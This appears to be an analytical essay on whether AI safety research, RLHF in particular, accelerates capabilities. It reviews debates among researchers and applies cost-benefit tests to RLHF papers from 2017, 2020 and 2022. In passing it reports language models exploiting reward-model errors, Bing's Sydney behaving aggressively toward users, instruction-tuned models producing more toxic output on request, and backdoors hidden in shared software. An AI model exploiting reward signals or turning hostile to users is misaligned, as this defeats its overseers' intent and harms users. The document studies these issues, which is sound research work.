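David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Project Proposal* around the time of the debate over releasing OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Krueger reported some consensus that people doing mainstream AI safety research need not worry much about advancing capabilities. New researchers might even work on capabilities to help their careers. Krueger thought the best argument for this was that somebody else would probably do the work anyway, likely within six months given the pace of research at the time.

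This test is easy to apply to a one-page proposal, and it covers effects on sales and reuse as well as performance, since a rival's version would have had them too. Krueger mostly agreed with it. Krueger had avoided some ambitious projects because of worries about capabilities, and each time somebody else did the work soon afterwards. That is weak evidence, because a project that would make one researcher's career tends to attract others, and an idea that nobody else takes up is easy to forget.

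Krueger's main complaint was that nobody seemed to have examined the question systematically. Researchers might hold the six-month view because they wanted to continue their work and saw that no colleague was worried. The proposal was for one to four people to spend up to two years writing guidelines on when to worry, when to drop a project and when to publish it differently. Researchers could start with less effort by recording each idea they set aside, with the date, and later checking how long it took someone else to publish it.

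### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, he published a defence of that work. The defence depends on three claims.

The most general argument is that safety research makes up a small part of all AI progress. Safety researchers are few, they are not trying to speed AI up, and each extra person adds less in a field where so many already work on capabilities. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a per cent in those years, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He put himself among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, but outside the top ten. He accepted that the details of a particular case could outweigh this general argument.

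He also argued that others would have adopted the method anyway. He thought RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' revenue because imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that as it came to matter more, somebody would be more certain to use it. For example, he thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good.

Christiano's own history of the work gives some reason to doubt that others would have developed RLHF within six months. He recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds.

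The remaining claim is that the safety gain was real. Christiano thought that researchers could not work productively on harder alignment problems until somebody had built the basic solutions. Like Anthropic, he argued that debate and other later proposals build on RLHF. But one objection he found fairly compelling was that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models like GPT-3, so safety researchers could have done something else until larger models arrived. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting in models about a hundred times smaller than those they actually required, so safety researchers gained less from the early start than he had planned.

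### Replaceable and important at once

In the comments on Christiano's post, one critic argued that his work on RLHF was neutral if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they would not have, because it advanced AI capabilities as a side effect. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that defenders of RLHF had earlier told people their work made a difference and might well not happen without them, so they could hardly claim after ChatGPT that it had been inevitable.

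Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most of science and engineering matters mainly in this way. He argued that nobody would call scaling up language models neutral just because somebody would have done it eventually. He had always expected RLHF to happen, but he thought doing it early let safety researchers start on the next problem.

This resolves the strict dilemma, since replaceability is a matter of months or years and someone can be replaceable and still useful. But if an early start benefits safety, it also does harm when companies get the method early. Christiano's argument therefore requires the work to have brought RLHF forward by more time for safety research than for companies, and he suggested that it did. OpenAI's researchers had worked on RLHF "before it was a big deal commercially", and without them it "would have got done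 later when it mattered". In the meantime, only safety researchers would have had much use for it.

That is coherent, but it requires that nobody finds a commercial use during those years. Christiano's critics could also have argued more forcefully that if companies are bound to develop a method soon, safety researchers can leave it to them and work on something companies will neglect. Hendrycks and Mazeika give much the same advice about capabilities in general.

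### If it were valuable, companies would be doing it

Habryka also remembered, with some doubt about the details, an argument that Christiano had used before ChatGPT. If human feedback would remove a bottleneck to selling language models, companies would already be working on it, because they wanted to sell them. They were not, so it probably would not remove one. This reasoning assumes that companies do not overlook valuable opportunities.

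*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture's 2023 reply to Christiano, objects that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure. Companies would have done the work anyway only if they knew about the method, believed it could work, had people who could build it, and expected customers to pay for the result. By Christiano's account, companies lacked that belief in 2017. He also attributed much of ChatGPT's success to the public not knowing how good language models already were, which suggests that demand was hard to see even in 2022.

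Companies' past neglect of a method predicts their future interest least well when safety research on the method succeeds. A team that shows the method works removes one of the reasons companies were neglecting it.

The argument that companies ignore RLHF because it is worth little to them is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they would soon have developed it anyway because it is worth a lot. Both can be true if its value is rising, but the answer then depends on when that value becomes high enough, which is about as hard to predict as the externality itself.

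Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* gives chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, as an example of a valuable method that went unused. According to the post, a small group of people involved with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run by a language model, knew the trick a few years before most researchers did, and laboratories trained models to do it once it was public. A commenter disputed nearly all of this, saying that the trick became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, that people inside laboratories had discussed it many times, and that the delay made almost no difference. Well-informed people therefore disagreed, even in hindsight, about whether companies had missed something.

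They also disagreed about substitutes for RLHF. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards some users. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that companies could not have sold a chatbot without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

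### How many weeks ChatGPT cost

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had been worth about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought this "totally unreasonable" until he learned that Habryka put total AI investment that year at $200 billion to $500 billion. He was willing to accept $10 billion as 2 to 5 per cent of that total.

Christiano and Habryka then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring AGI. Christiano thought that 2 to 5 per cent more investment might bring it forward by one or two weeks, and he guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks for the release. He thought that the new money would be spent more directly on AGI than most AI investment, and so count for three to five times as much, and that ChatGPT might have greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. The first reason accounts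 for much of the gap, since multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks.

These figures are for releasing a product, which is a different decision from doing the research behind it. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make it responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, so his figure for RLHF should be close to zero. They differed by less than a factor of ten on the launch but by much more on the research, even though both knew the field well and had already seen the outcome. A researcher in 2019 would have had to guess the same quantities without knowing that ChatGPT would exist.

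### Months gained and months brought forward

All these arguments compare two amounts of time. Let *S* be the months of safety progress that a piece of research gains, and *K* the months by which it brings capability progress forward. Let *w* be the number of months of safety progress needed to make up for one month of faster capabilities. The net value is

$$V = S - wK$$

and the test flags the research if *V* is negative.

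In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Rohin Shah, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind, proposed estimating *K* by how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. He was answering Conjecture's claim that a small push early in an exponential process has large consequences later. If capabilities double every year and a discovery immediately raises them by 10 per cent, the field would have needed about 1.7 months to make the same gain without it. Every later milestone therefore arrives about 1.7 months early, whether the discovery comes in the first year or the tenth.

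Conjecture made a better point about investment. If an impressive result attracts money, it may speed up later progress as well as give it a head start. In that case, Shah's estimate is too low, and anyone using it has to add the effect of the money separately, as Habryka and Christiano tried to do.

Another commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* made an estimate for safety research as a whole, using three guesses:

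- Safety researchers make up 1 to 10 per cent of AI researchers.
- If they ignore externalities, they accelerate capabilities 10 per cent as much as they would by working on capabilities directly.
- Accelerating capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good.

Multiplying these guesses together puts the harm from externalities at 1 to 10 per cent of the value of the safety work. The commenter thought this deserved some attention but should rarely decide which safety project to pursue, especially as avoiding a large share of safety topics would be a serious loss. The commenter also recognised that the second guess was the main point of disagreement. If the true figure for that guess is 100 per cent, the harm is 10 to 100 per cent of the value, and at 1,000 per cent it equals or exceeds the value.

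An average like this can hide the cases that matter. Suppose that 99 safety projects out of 100 do nothing for capabilities, and the last accelerates them ten times as much as ordinary capabilities work by the same people would. The average is still 10 per cent, but for that one project the harm is between one and ten times the benefit. Christiano's first premise has the same limitation, and the critics argued that RLHF was the exception.

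Neither estimate shows how replaceability enters. To include it, let *R*<sub>S</sub> be the number of months until safety researchers would otherwise have had the method, and *R*<sub>K</sub> the number until companies would have. Suppose that each month of having it early moves safety forward by *a* months and capabilities by *b* months. Then

$$V = aR_S - wbR_K$$

The following table uses invented values of 0.4 for *a* and 0.05 for *b*, with the commenter's 10 for *w*.

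| Who would otherwise have had the method, and when | *S* | *K* | *V* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone after 6 months | 2.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | Flagged |
| Everyone after 24 months | 9.6 | 1.2 | −2.4 | Flagged |
| Companies after 6 months, safety researchers after 24 | 9.6 | 0.3 | +6.6 | Cleared |
| Safety researchers after 6 months, companies after 24 | 2.4 | 1.2 | −9.6 | Flagged |

If everyone would have waited equally long for the method, the length of the wait changes the size of *V* but not its sign. If somebody else would have done the work within six months, the harm and the benefit both shrink in the same proportion, so a bad project becomes less bad but not good. The critics are right on this point. The sign can change only if the two waits differ, for example because a company would have developed the method and kept it private. Christiano's account of RLHF is closest to the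 third row.

The method is the same in every row, so a researcher could not find out which row applies by experimenting on a model. The result is also sensitive to *w*. If *w* is 5 instead of 10, the first two rows are positive, at 0.9 and 3.6.

### Whether all months are worth the same

So far *w* has been constant, but a month of extra time may be worth more at some stages than at others. Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would create an "overhang", a gap between what AI systems can do and what people have got them to do. People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they noticed the gap.

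A reply under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* suggests that making AI a year more advanced in appearance today might bring powerful AI only half a year closer, because building computers and training staff would still take time. The world would lose a year now and regain half a year later. If a later year is twice as useful for safety, because researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, the loss and the gain cancel out. If the world regains only a quarter of a year, half the loss remains.

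Conjecture objected that there is no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability. This is a serious problem for using the argument as a test, because nearly any advance could be described as something existing models could already do.

Nate Soares of MIRI came to the opposite conclusion in 2022. In *a note about differential technological development*, he rejected the common defence that a project advances alignment more than capabilities, and thought that most such research did more harm than good. His reason was that some safety work has to happen in sequence, and adding people cannot make it faster.

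Soares imagined that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, for example with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can run at the same time, but each takes 25 years however many people work on it. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too few even if the research also completes all 900 parallel person-years. Such a project could still score very well on the formula above, because *S* adds up both kinds of safety progress as if they were interchangeable.

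As a rule of thumb, Soares thought that many people could divide up work based on observing present-day models, while work that needs new concepts tends to be sequential and might even require a new generation of researchers brought up on the old, flawed concepts. He was therefore most critical of empirical research that also advances capabilities, and more tolerant of unusual theoretical research, provided that nobody published the dangerous parts. MIRI did that kind of theoretical research, but he had some criticism of it too. He noted that if unusual work shortens the time to AGI at all, it may shorten it a lot, because someone else is less likely to have the same idea within months or years than with mainstream work.

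One reader of Soares's note asked for numbers. Another asked whether building AGI also has sequential steps. If it does, a safety project that only speeds up the part many people can share would hardly change when AGI arrives. A third pointed out that the examples came from mathematics and theoretical work, and that engineering is much easier to divide up, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. The reply was that nobody yet understands alignment well enough to treat it as engineering. The importance of sequential time therefore depends on how hard alignment is. Soares considered sequential years the scarcest resource, but people who expect today's methods to be nearly sufficient have little reason to count them separately.

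### Which safety research rivals could share

A government may also care who benefits from an advance. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider joint research between states such as the United States and China. They cite RLHF as a safety technique with a capability externality. Their test is whether cooperation would advance capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up in capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

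| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide? | Helps a rival catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used | Unlikely, though some formal methods could reveal unknown properties of a system | Avoidable if the parties check only what they all already know |
| Shared protocols and safety standards | Unlikely, because they write down existing knowledge | Very little |
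| Shared computers and research software | Possibly, because capabilities researchers can use the same tools | Possibly, though partners could see what a rival was doing on a shared system |
| Tests of what models can do | Not directly, though developers may chase a high score | Possibly, if partners share ways of getting the best performance out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two areas easier for rivals to share than the last two. Their example for the last row is the instruction to "think step by step", which testers use to find the limit of a model's abilities. Some companies have since built it into their products.

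They raise replaceability when discussing software, suggesting that new tools may add little because so many already exist. Replaceability matters even more when one country is trying to catch up with another. A shared technique might save a country that is two years behind up to two years, but no more than a month if it would have had the technique next month anyway. Sometimes the leading country wants its rival to have the technique. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons, and both countries gained from a lower risk of accidents.

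The test covers only the risks of cooperation, leaving the specific benefits to later work. It can rank joint work on verification as safer than joint work on testing, but it can't determine whether either is worth doing.

### When research speeds up

Krueger tied the six-month figure to the pace of research at the time, which has since changed. If the whole field doubled its speed with the help of AI, as METR estimates Anthropic has on well-defined tasks, a rival would catch up in three months instead of six. By Shah's method, a discovery once worth six months of the field's progress would be worth three, so any single piece of research would be more replaceable.

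AI assistants may not speed up all research equally, however. They have helped most where a score shows whether an idea works, so they are better suited to the search for better training methods than to the search for new concepts in alignment. In the third row of the earlier table, suppose that companies would now have the method after 3 months while safety researchers would still wait 24. *V* rises from 6.6 to 8.1, and the project looks better. But faster progress also leaves less time before AGI, so each remaining month may be worth more. If *w* doubles to 20, *V* falls back to 6.6.

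Soares's example has less margin for error. If capabilities research runs twice as fast from the start, AGI arrives in 13 years instead of 26. If AI also doubles the speed of the sequential safety work, that work takes 12.5 years instead of 25 and finishes six months before AGI, so it would be too late if safety research brought AGI forward by seven months. If AI cannot speed it up, the work finishes 12 years late even if safety research does nothing to advance capabilities.

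Faster research also makes the inference about commercial bottlenecks more reliable in one respect. When an assistant can run an experiment in an afternoon, researchers dismiss fewer ideas as impractical without testing them. But much of that testing happens inside companies that keep their methods private. A safety researcher who thinks of a promising training method therefore has less chance than Krueger had of finding out whether it is new or already in use at several companies.

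## Human feedback under the tests

RLHF reached customers in stages, so it makes sense to test it at three cut-off dates. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. In September 2020, OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. On 27 January 2022, it made its InstructGPT models the default for its customers. The oldest of the five tests, MIRI's, dates from November 2018, so nobody could have consulted any of them in 2017. This section works out what the verdicts would have been.

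### How RLHF works

People can often recognise a good result without being able to define it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to express "well scrambled" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a robot that maximised a slightly wrong formula could score well and still ruin the egg. RLHF replaces the formula with people's choices. For a language model, it works like this:

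1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. People repeat this thousands of times.
2. Developers train a reward model on these choices, so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a person would pick.
3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

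The prediction in step 2 uses the formula

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73 per cent of people would pick A. When a person picks B, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses them.

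The reward model makes the method affordable because it can score any number of answers without a person reading them. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the programs did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the American minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

But a reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained summarisers harder and harder against an early reward model. People liked the summaries better at first and then worse, until the reward model was giving higher scores to summaries that people tended to reject. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

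$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, the two π's are the probabilities of the answer under the new and the original model, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.02 and an answer has 100 words, each 10 per cent more likely under the new model. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is about 9.5, so the answer's score drops by 0.19 points.

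### June 2017: games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues hid the score from the learning program, so it had to learn from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They measured its performance against a program trained in the usual way on the true score.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons of clips nearly matched training on the true score. Training on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than training on the true score, but a computer generated those comparisons by looking up which clip had the higher true score.

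The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the program trained on human feedback beat the ordinary program, which rarely passed another car by chance. People rewarded any progress towards passing, so the program trained on their feedback had something to learn from. But a different standard algorithm did about as well. In Qbert, the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On most of the games, human feedback was about as good as the same number of computer-generated comparisons or slightly worse. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even training on the computer-generated comparisons never worked as well as training on the true score.

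The researchers also taught behaviours that had no score. They used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to train a simulated robot to do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give reward in Atari games as an example of a measure of general capabilities, so their balance test is easy to apply here. Human feedback seldom beat existing methods on that measure and often did worse, so it passes the test. But it fails if capability means the range of things people can get a machine to do, because it added tasks, such as the backflip, for which nobody could write a score.

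Only the stricter version of the test, which asks for almost no gain in capabilities, can be applied to the 2017 paper. The looser version compares the capability gain with a safety gain, which the paper did not measure separately. A program that did what people wanted also performed the task well, so the same score measured both.

Anthropic's rule classifies research by the researchers' aim, but Christiano and colleagues stated two aims. They wrote that learning goals from people would be a significant step towards addressing concerns about misaligned AI, and that removing the need for a well-defined reward "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". The first aim falls under alignment capabilities and the second under capabilities, so the rule doesn't settle how to classify the paper. Anthropic's 2023 list names RLHF under alignment capabilities. But Anthropic was already using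 RLHF when it wrote the list, so relying on it would mean using hindsight in a test meant to judge research in advance.

### September 2020: summaries of Reddit posts

By 2020 OpenAI had large language models. Stiennon and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then trained some of these models further with RLHF and hired people to compare the models' summaries with the users' own.

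People preferred summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the users' own 61 per cent of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate, 43 per cent of the time. The larger model had also been trained for this task, so a lack of task training does not explain why it did worse than the RLHF model.

The RLHF models' advantage was smaller than it looks, partly because they wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points. The researchers also spent thousands of hours of labellers' time on comparisons but could not afford to collect the same amount of high-quality summaries for the imitating models, so some of the gain may have come from the extra human effort rather than from reinforcement learning.

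Even so, RLHF improved summary quality more than a tenfold increase in model size did, which clearly made the models more useful. Capabilities researchers had also worked on summarisation for years, which would be a tick on the X-Risk Sheet. The labellers did find a safety benefit, since RLHF summaries made fewer statements that were not in the original post, but the improvement was especially large in how much of the post's important information the summaries covered. If capability is measured by usefulness, the balance test flags RLHF at this date.

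The researchers did not report general tests of the models before and after RLHF, so academic benchmarks cannot show whether it advanced capabilities. They did examine ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, which counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. ROUGE agreed with people's choices about 57 per cent of the time when both summaries came from models trained by imitation. When both came from RLHF models, agreement fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. A laboratory relying on ROUGE would have had trouble seeing whether RLHF helped.

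The aim was clearer than in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were "primarily motivated" by the benefits of aligning AI with its designers' preferences. They added that mistakes by future systems would be harder to spot and more serious than a bad summary. The work passes Anthropic's rule on that basis. They also called the methods "generic techniques" and suggested applying them to dialogue, translation, speech and music. That passage alone would have been enough to flag the work under a rule about how others could reuse it.

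### January 2022: InstructGPT

AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper on 27 January, so the paper's results fall within the cut-off even though its best-known version is from March. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that InstructGPT models had been in beta for more than a year and that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

About 40 contractors supplied the feedback. They wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine of its answers to each prompt. Ranking is efficient because ordering nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports that RLHF alone made GPT-3 worse at several academic tasks. To counter this, the researchers mixed some further training on ordinary text into the reinforcement learning step.

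People preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions, people still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should stick to the text provided, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

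These are some of the scores for the largest models on academic tests, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | InstructGPT (RLHF plus ordinary text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| Judging whether a passage supports a conclusion (RTE) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD 2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
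| Reasoning with numbers in a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Mixing in ordinary text recovered most of the losses in question answering and translation, but not on DROP. The simple average over the paper's eight academic tasks, leaving out summarisation, falls from 58.9 for GPT-3 to 57.7 for InstructGPT. With worked examples in the prompt, it rises from 63.1 to 64.8. Averaging different kinds of score is crude, but it suggests the overall change was small in either direction.

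### One test, two verdicts

If academic benchmarks measure capability, the balance test clears InstructGPT. The paper's figures are even good enough for a rough estimate of the trend. Between GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion, the HellaSwag score rose by 23.2 points. The share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, as graded by another model, rose by 5.8 points. That makes the slope β about 0.25. InstructGPT gained 2.6 points on HellaSwag and 43.8 on TruthfulQA compared with GPT-3 of the same size, so

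$$D = 43.8 - 0.25 \times 2.6 \approx 43$$

Almost none of the gain in truthfulness was a by-product of greater capability, at least as HellaSwag measures it.

If capability means usefulness to the people who use the model, the result is the opposite. People preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, so RLHF increased usefulness more than making the model over 100 times larger did. RLHF therefore fails the stricter standard by a wide margin. The small model also fails the looser standard, because human graders found it slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size. The looser standard can't be applied to the largest model, because there was no larger GPT-3 from which to estimate how truthfulness rises with usefulness beyond that point.

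Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide supports both readings. It recommends measuring capabilities with standard benchmarks, but its list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions.

The argument for academic benchmarks is that they more closely measure what a model knows and can work out, which affects the worst harm it could do. Before RLHF, GPT-3 could answer questions about code or write in other languages, but it needed more careful prompting. On this view, RLHF made existing abilities easier to use and added few new ones.

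The argument for judging by usefulness is that the benchmarks tested tasks most customers did not want. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of what customers asked for, and classification and question answering about 18 per cent. Anyone worried that safety research will attract customers and investment should therefore have given more weight to the preference results.

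Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. The researchers concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was at that point "more cost-effective than training larger models", at least for their customers' tasks. They meant this as good news for alignment, and it was, but it also gave any company selling language models a reason to adopt RLHF ten months before ChatGPT was released.

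The choice of safety measure matters too. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when asked to be biased, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. Making a model better at following instructions also makes it better at following bad ones. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

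InstructGPT passes Anthropic's rule because the researchers' stated purpose was to make models helpful, honest and harmless. In a footnote, they acknowledged that companies commonly train models on human data before releasing them. They said their own work differed because it aimed to advance the alignment of general-purpose models, not to get good performance in one company's application. This resembles the imaginary case of two teams that run the same experiment for different reasons, except that OpenAI had both reasons.

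### Secrecy by default, and the correlation test

Three of the five tests give the same result at every date: MIRI's default, the capabilities correlation and replaceability.

MIRI's default flags each paper until somebody names a specific safety benefit of releasing it. The flag might not have lasted long, because each paper described one. The benefit in 2017 was a practical way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down, and in 2020 it was progress towards supervising systems whose mistakes are hard to see. By 2022, OpenAI could add that publishing would let others check an alignment method on real customers' requests. MIRI never specified how large a benefit must be, so it is unclear whether these would have been enough. Withholding the paper in January 2022 would also have had less effect, because customers already had the models.

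The capabilities correlation requires scores from many finished models, and nobody had them because the programs of 2017 each learned a single game or robotics task from scratch. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models of different sizes and found that each doubling in size made them about 1.8 percentage points better at predicting people's choices, or about 11 points from the smallest to the largest. This hints that learning what people prefer gets easier as models grow, but it doesn't show what RLHF does to a model.

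In 2022, the InstructGPT paper gave safety scores for three sizes of GPT-3. With three models, a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 unless there are ties. The correlation is 0.5 for truthful and informative answers and −1 for avoiding toxic language, although the three toxicity scores differ by only 0.003. This is too little evidence to base a decision on. *Safetywashing* did not report its correlations between human preference and capability until two years later.

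### Whether others would have done it

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used an approach that work from 2012 had applied to much simpler tasks. Nobody had scaled it up to modern reinforcement learning in the five years between, which counts against the view that somebody else would have done so within six months. On the other hand, modern reinforcement learning was only a few years old, and several groups had recently begun scaling up related ways of learning goals. Christiano and colleagues came from both OpenAI and DeepMind, so two of the laboratories best placed to do the work independently were already doing it together.

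The 2020 work had closer competitors. A year earlier, other researchers had trained a summariser on 2,500 human ratings, and people had used human feedback for dialogue, translation and storytelling. But few of them could have matched its scale. Besides the labelling, Stiennon and colleagues needed models like GPT-3, and the reinforcement learning for one 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days).

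By January 2022 there were substitutes for RLHF, and OpenAI had tested two of them, FLAN and T0. Both methods trained a model on a large collection of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on each collection. Its contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 version 79 per cent of the time. Training a model to imitate the contractors' example answers worked better than either, though less well than RLHF. A rival could therefore have gained part of the benefit without RLHF, which somewhat supports Christiano's later argument about imitation learning.

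None of this shows whether the net value is positive or negative. That depends on whether companies or safety researchers would have waited longer for the method. OpenAI had the method by 2022, but outsiders could only guess what its rivals were doing in private. The test is inconclusive at all three dates.

Anthropic's RLHF assistant is poor evidence that RLHF was replaceable, although its timing seems to support the six-month view. Bai and colleagues published it in April 2022, less than three months after the InstructGPT announcement. But Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both the Anthropic paper and the 2017 one, and Amanda Askell had worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Without the OpenAI work, Anthropic's version might not have followed so soon.

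### How the alignment tax changed with size

The Anthropic paper also changed the evidence on how RLHF affects academic benchmarks, but it appeared after the last cut-off. Bai and colleagues trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the small models' scores on general tests but mostly raised those of the two largest. The large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had not mixed ordinary text into the training to protect these scores.

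With these results, the balance test would flag RLHF for large models even on academic benchmarks. In January, the same measure would have cleared RLHF. But the two companies' methods differed in other ways. Anthropic also trained for harmlessness, used larger reward models and skipped the stage of imitating people's example answers, so the new result may partly reflect a different version of RLHF.

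Two features of the study may have exaggerated the effect of size. People gave feedback almost entirely on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data suited the largest model best. Bai and colleagues also listed the possible answers in multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. They suspected that this format made some of the improvements with size look more sudden than they were.

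They also asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on the best of what it could already do. During much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point. Picking the best of many answers from the original model, which cannot teach it anything new, gives a similar curve. They conjectured that RLHF also works by concentrating the model on its best existing behavior. If this is right, RLHF mostly changed how much of a model's ability people could use, which would explain why preference scores changed so much more than academic ones.

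### The warning of May and June 2022

Hendrycks and Woodside explicitly warned in May 2022 that training a model on people's preferences can advance capabilities, and Hendrycks and Mazeika repeated the warning in June. The preferences are mostly about how well the model does a task, such as summarising a text or writing code, though researchers may describe the training as teaching it human values. People prefer smarter models, so training on such preferences "can amount to making models more generally intelligent". Companies had long collected similar feedback to improve their translation, search and advertising systems, without safety in mind.

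The second part of the warning concerned safety directly. People's preferences can be inconsistent or poorly thought out, and they depend on the situation, so they may be a bad guide in a world changed by advanced AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommended modelling lasting human values instead, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. They expected this to help much less with general tasks. That expectation is open to question, since Hendrycks and others later found that scores on a benchmark of everyday moral norms also rise with capability.

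The warning showed some foresight. It identified preference learning as a source of capability externalities about six months before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had heard of RLHF. But it came four months after OpenAI had made InstructGPT its default model, and Hendrycks and Mazeika cited Bai and colleagues' results, so they were describing an effect that two laboratories had already measured. The warning came too late to influence the research behind ChatGPT, though it could have influenced the decision to release it in November 2022.

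The explanation that "people prefer smarter models" was also only partly right. In one OpenAI comparison, people preferred the small InstructGPT model to the large GPT-3 because it did what they asked, even though it scored 55.2 on HellaSwag and GPT-3 scored 78.1. A laboratory that took the explanation literally would have checked its benchmarks, found little change in January 2022, and missed the effect on customers.

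### Verdicts on RLHF

The balance test has two rows here because its verdict depends on the measure of capability. Both rows use the stricter standard.

| Test | June 2017 | September 2020 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding by default | Flagged, unless somebody accepts the case for teaching goals that people cannot write down | Flagged, unless somebody accepts the case for supervising systems whose mistakes are hard to see | Flagged, unless somebody accepts the case for testing alignment on real requests; customers already had the models |
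| Aim of the research | No verdict: the paper aimed both to reduce misalignment and to extend reinforcement learning | Cleared: alignment was the main stated motive | Cleared: the stated purpose was a helpful, honest and harmless model |
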